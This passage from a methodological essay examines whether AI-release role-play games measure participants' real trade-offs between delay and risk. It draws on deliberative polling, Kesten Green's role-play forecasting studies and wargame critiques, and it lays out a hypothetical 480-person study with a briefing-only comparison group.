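If a player's trade-off rate changes during the game, people disagree about whether to trust the earlier or the later figure. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, argues that most people have had little reason to think hard about public policy, so their answers to an ordinary poll may be little more than guesses. He would give more weight to what they think after reading balanced material and hearing from people who disagree. On this view, a player's answer before the game is less trustworthy than the answer after it.

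Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, points out that discussion also has effects unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Groups tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view most members already held, partly because they hear more arguments on that side. Participants in the Utrecht workshop may have moved further towards steering because they heard good reasons, or because most of them already leaned that way.

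Games add other influences, such as a dramatic ending. Researchers can measure the effect of the ending by letting dice decide it. Suppose every team that deploys its system knows that the system has a 70% chance of being safe. Some teams roll well and win, and others cause a catastrophe. Only chance separates the two groups, and neither learns anything new about the odds from its roll. If the unlucky players then demand much longer delays than the lucky ones, they are reacting to how the game ended.

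This comparison needs only the rolls, the stated odds and a private vote afterwards, so organisers could add it to games they already run. The facilitator would have to fix the odds in advance, because adjusting them to suit each team's safety work might make the unlucky teams differ from the lucky ones in ways other than luck.

A change in players' preferences is easier to defend if it happens whichever way the game ends, and if players can explain which fact or argument persuaded them. Someone who had never thought about patients waiting for a treatment may well have a better-informed view once another player mentions them. Researchers should publish the rates from both before and after the game in any case, because some readers will distrust answers given after discussion and others will distrust snap answers.

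### Whether games predict real decisions

The best evidence that role-play resembles real life comes from Kesten Green's forecasting studies. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting how six real disputes had ended. The disputes included a nurses' pay dispute, a conflict between American football players and team owners, and a disguised version of an investment decision at British Steel.

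Role-players, most of them students, each read a description of one character and of the dispute. They then met in groups and acted it out, usually for up to an hour. Afterwards they chose the option on a short list that matched their group's decision, and Green counted that choice as a forecast. Other participants read the material and picked the most likely decision without role-playing. Game theorists received the same descriptions by email. Green (2004) later reported results for eight disputes, three of them new, in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*.

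| Method | Correct forecasts, six disputes (2002) | Correct forecasts, eight disputes (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 64% | 62% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 32% |

In the first study, picking at random would have been right 27% of the time. People who only read about a dispute did hardly any better, while role-players were right more than twice as often. In the nurses' dispute, 18 of the 22 groups reached the same agreement as the real negotiators.

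The results drew several published comments. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the biases in the design favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play is probably larger. Armstrong is not neutral, since the role-play data for four of the original six disputes came from his own earlier research. Green (2002) replies in *Embroiled in a conflict* that the commentators' concerns don't threaten his conclusion.

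The two studies cover only about nine disputes, and having 22 groups act out the same dispute shows little about how well the method would work on another. Role-play also took more people and more time, which could explain some of the improvement. In the British Steel case, each forecast took ten students up to an hour, while people judging it alone spent about 15 minutes on average. The game theorists may not have been typical, because only 21 of the 558 Green contacted sent forecasts.

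The short lists matter most for AI. Green knew how each dispute had ended and could make sure the list included the actual decision, but a researcher studying the release of future AI systems can't know whether her list includes what governments will eventually do.

### Why a correct forecast doesn't validate a value

Suppose a game about AI licensing correctly predicts that a government will choose the six-month review. In the example above, everyone with a rate between 0.25 and 1 year per percentage point would choose that policy. If the decision followed the players' preferences, the correct forecast shows only that their rate is somewhere in that fourfold range.

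The decision may not have followed their preferences. The law might have allowed no review longer than six months, or the largest developer might have threatened to leave the country. A good role-play would reproduce that pressure and forecast the decision correctly even if every player privately wanted a longer delay.

An accurate measure of people's values could also produce a bad forecast of what their government will do. If most citizens say they would accept a two-year delay, their answers may still be accurate even if their government releases the system immediately. Predicting official decisions is therefore a poor test of whether a game measures preferences well, though it is a useful test of whether the game represents politics well. A game fails that test if its forecasts are no better than those of people who have only read the briefing.

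Green could check his forecasts of negotiations and investment decisions once those had ended, but nobody can check in 2026 whether a player who claims to care about people living in 2075 really does. The nearest substitute is to see whether her answers predict smaller choices she makes soon afterwards, such as giving away part of her payment to protect the next group of participants. Even that would show only that she was willing to make a small sacrifice for people who exist now.

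### Students, experts and repeated games

Green's work provides a little evidence on whether players need to be experts. For the British Steel case, he gave the leading roles in eight groups to students who described themselves as natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of the eight were right, compared with five of the other nine groups. He also ran the nurses' dispute with two groups of people who had relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement when he stopped them after an hour and a half, but both then picked the real outcome as the most likely. Two groups are far too few to compare with the students.

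Experience doesn't seem to remove bias either. Babcock and colleagues point to signs of self-serving judgement among experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts. A lawyer might need to lose many cases before suspecting that her own predictions, rather than unfair judges, were the problem.

Students may be adequate for finding out how a negotiation is likely to go, because the situation and the roles determine much of how players behave. But they are a bad choice for measuring what the public or officials want. Using more expert players wouldn't fix this, since a minister's preferences are no better than a student's as a measure of a nurse's. The players have to come from the population whose trade-off rate the researchers intend to report.

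Running a game many times would help separate the players' preferences from chance, but most wargames don't meet the usual standards for an experiment. Contributors to War on the Rocks say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed lacked adequate controls and hadn't properly tested whether their results were statistically significant. In one of the better examples, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises, varying what different groups knew about their own weaknesses and their opponent's.

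The same contributors also warn that games give players a strong bias towards action that doesn't exist in reality. In an AI game this could easily look like impatience, because releasing a system is an action and waiting isn't. Designers could test for this by changing the default, so that teams have to order the release in half the games, and in the other half it goes ahead unless they stop it. If releases are much less common when teams have to order them, the ordinary version probably isn't exaggerating their haste. If releases are equally common in both, the default doesn't matter. The bias towards action would be a serious worry only if releases are more common when teams have to order them.

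### A study that would test the method

One study could run most of these tests together. A hypothetical version, with numbers realistic for a well-funded project, would recruit 480 adults from the general public and divide them into 40 sessions of 12.

1. Before anyone mentions roles, each participant privately chooses between ten pairs of policies with different delays and risks. They also say how much of each stated risk reduction they believe. The wording and the first pair vary at random.
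2. Chance assigns half the sessions to a game and half to a briefing of the same length, with the same facts and the same stated odds. People in the briefing can ask questions but don't take roles, compete or vote.
3. Four facilitators each lead five games and five briefings. Two of them are very worried about AI and two are not. Participants don't choose their facilitator.
4. In the games, chance also assigns the roles, and the dice odds are the same for every team that deploys.
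5. Straight after the session and before any debrief, everyone privately repeats the ten choices. They also make one choice with real consequences, such as the one about access to an AI tool and a donation.
6. Six months later, they answer the ten pairs again online, without a facilitator.

The study needs a comparison group that gets the briefing but doesn't play. If it compared players only with people who did nothing, it couldn't separate the effect of playing from the effect of learning some facts about AI.

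Imagine that the average trade-off rates, in years of delay per percentage point of risk that participants believed in, came out like this:

| Group | Before | Straight after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing, any facilitator | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Game, unworried facilitator | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Game, worried facilitator | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Learning the facts doubled the rate from 1 year to 2, and the change lasted. Playing the game had no further effect when the facilitator was unworried. When the facilitator was worried, the rate rose by another two years, to 4, but that increase had disappeared six months later. A researcher could therefore reasonably report a rate of 2 years and discard the higher figure.

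The result would be harder to interpret if both game groups rose to 4 and stayed there while the briefing group stopped at 2. The lasting effect of playing could then come from either a better understanding of competition or a vivid memory of losing. Comparing players who rolled well with players who rolled badly would help distinguish these explanations.

Even a study of this size could miss modest effects. With 240 people in each half and the coefficients from the earlier logit example, it could reliably detect a difference in rates as small as 2 versus 2.9 years if every answer were independent. But people in the same session influence one another. If that made their answers even slightly alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), a session of 12 people would provide only as much information as about eight independent people, and the smallest reliably detectable difference would grow to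 2 versus about 3.2 years. Adding more sessions would therefore help more than adding people to each session.

The study also had only two facilitators of each kind, so it couldn't separate the effects of their worry about AI from those of their personal style. Having ten facilitators lead four sessions each would cost more in training but would separate these effects much better.

People who drop out before the follow-up could bias its results, particularly if the players alarmed by the game are the most eager to return. The researchers could withhold a large part of the payment until the final answers arrive, and check whether the people who left had earlier answered differently from those who stayed. Before the first session, they should also publish what would count as failure, including how large a gap between the developers' and regulators' private rates would lead the researchers to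 stop treating those rates as the players' own.
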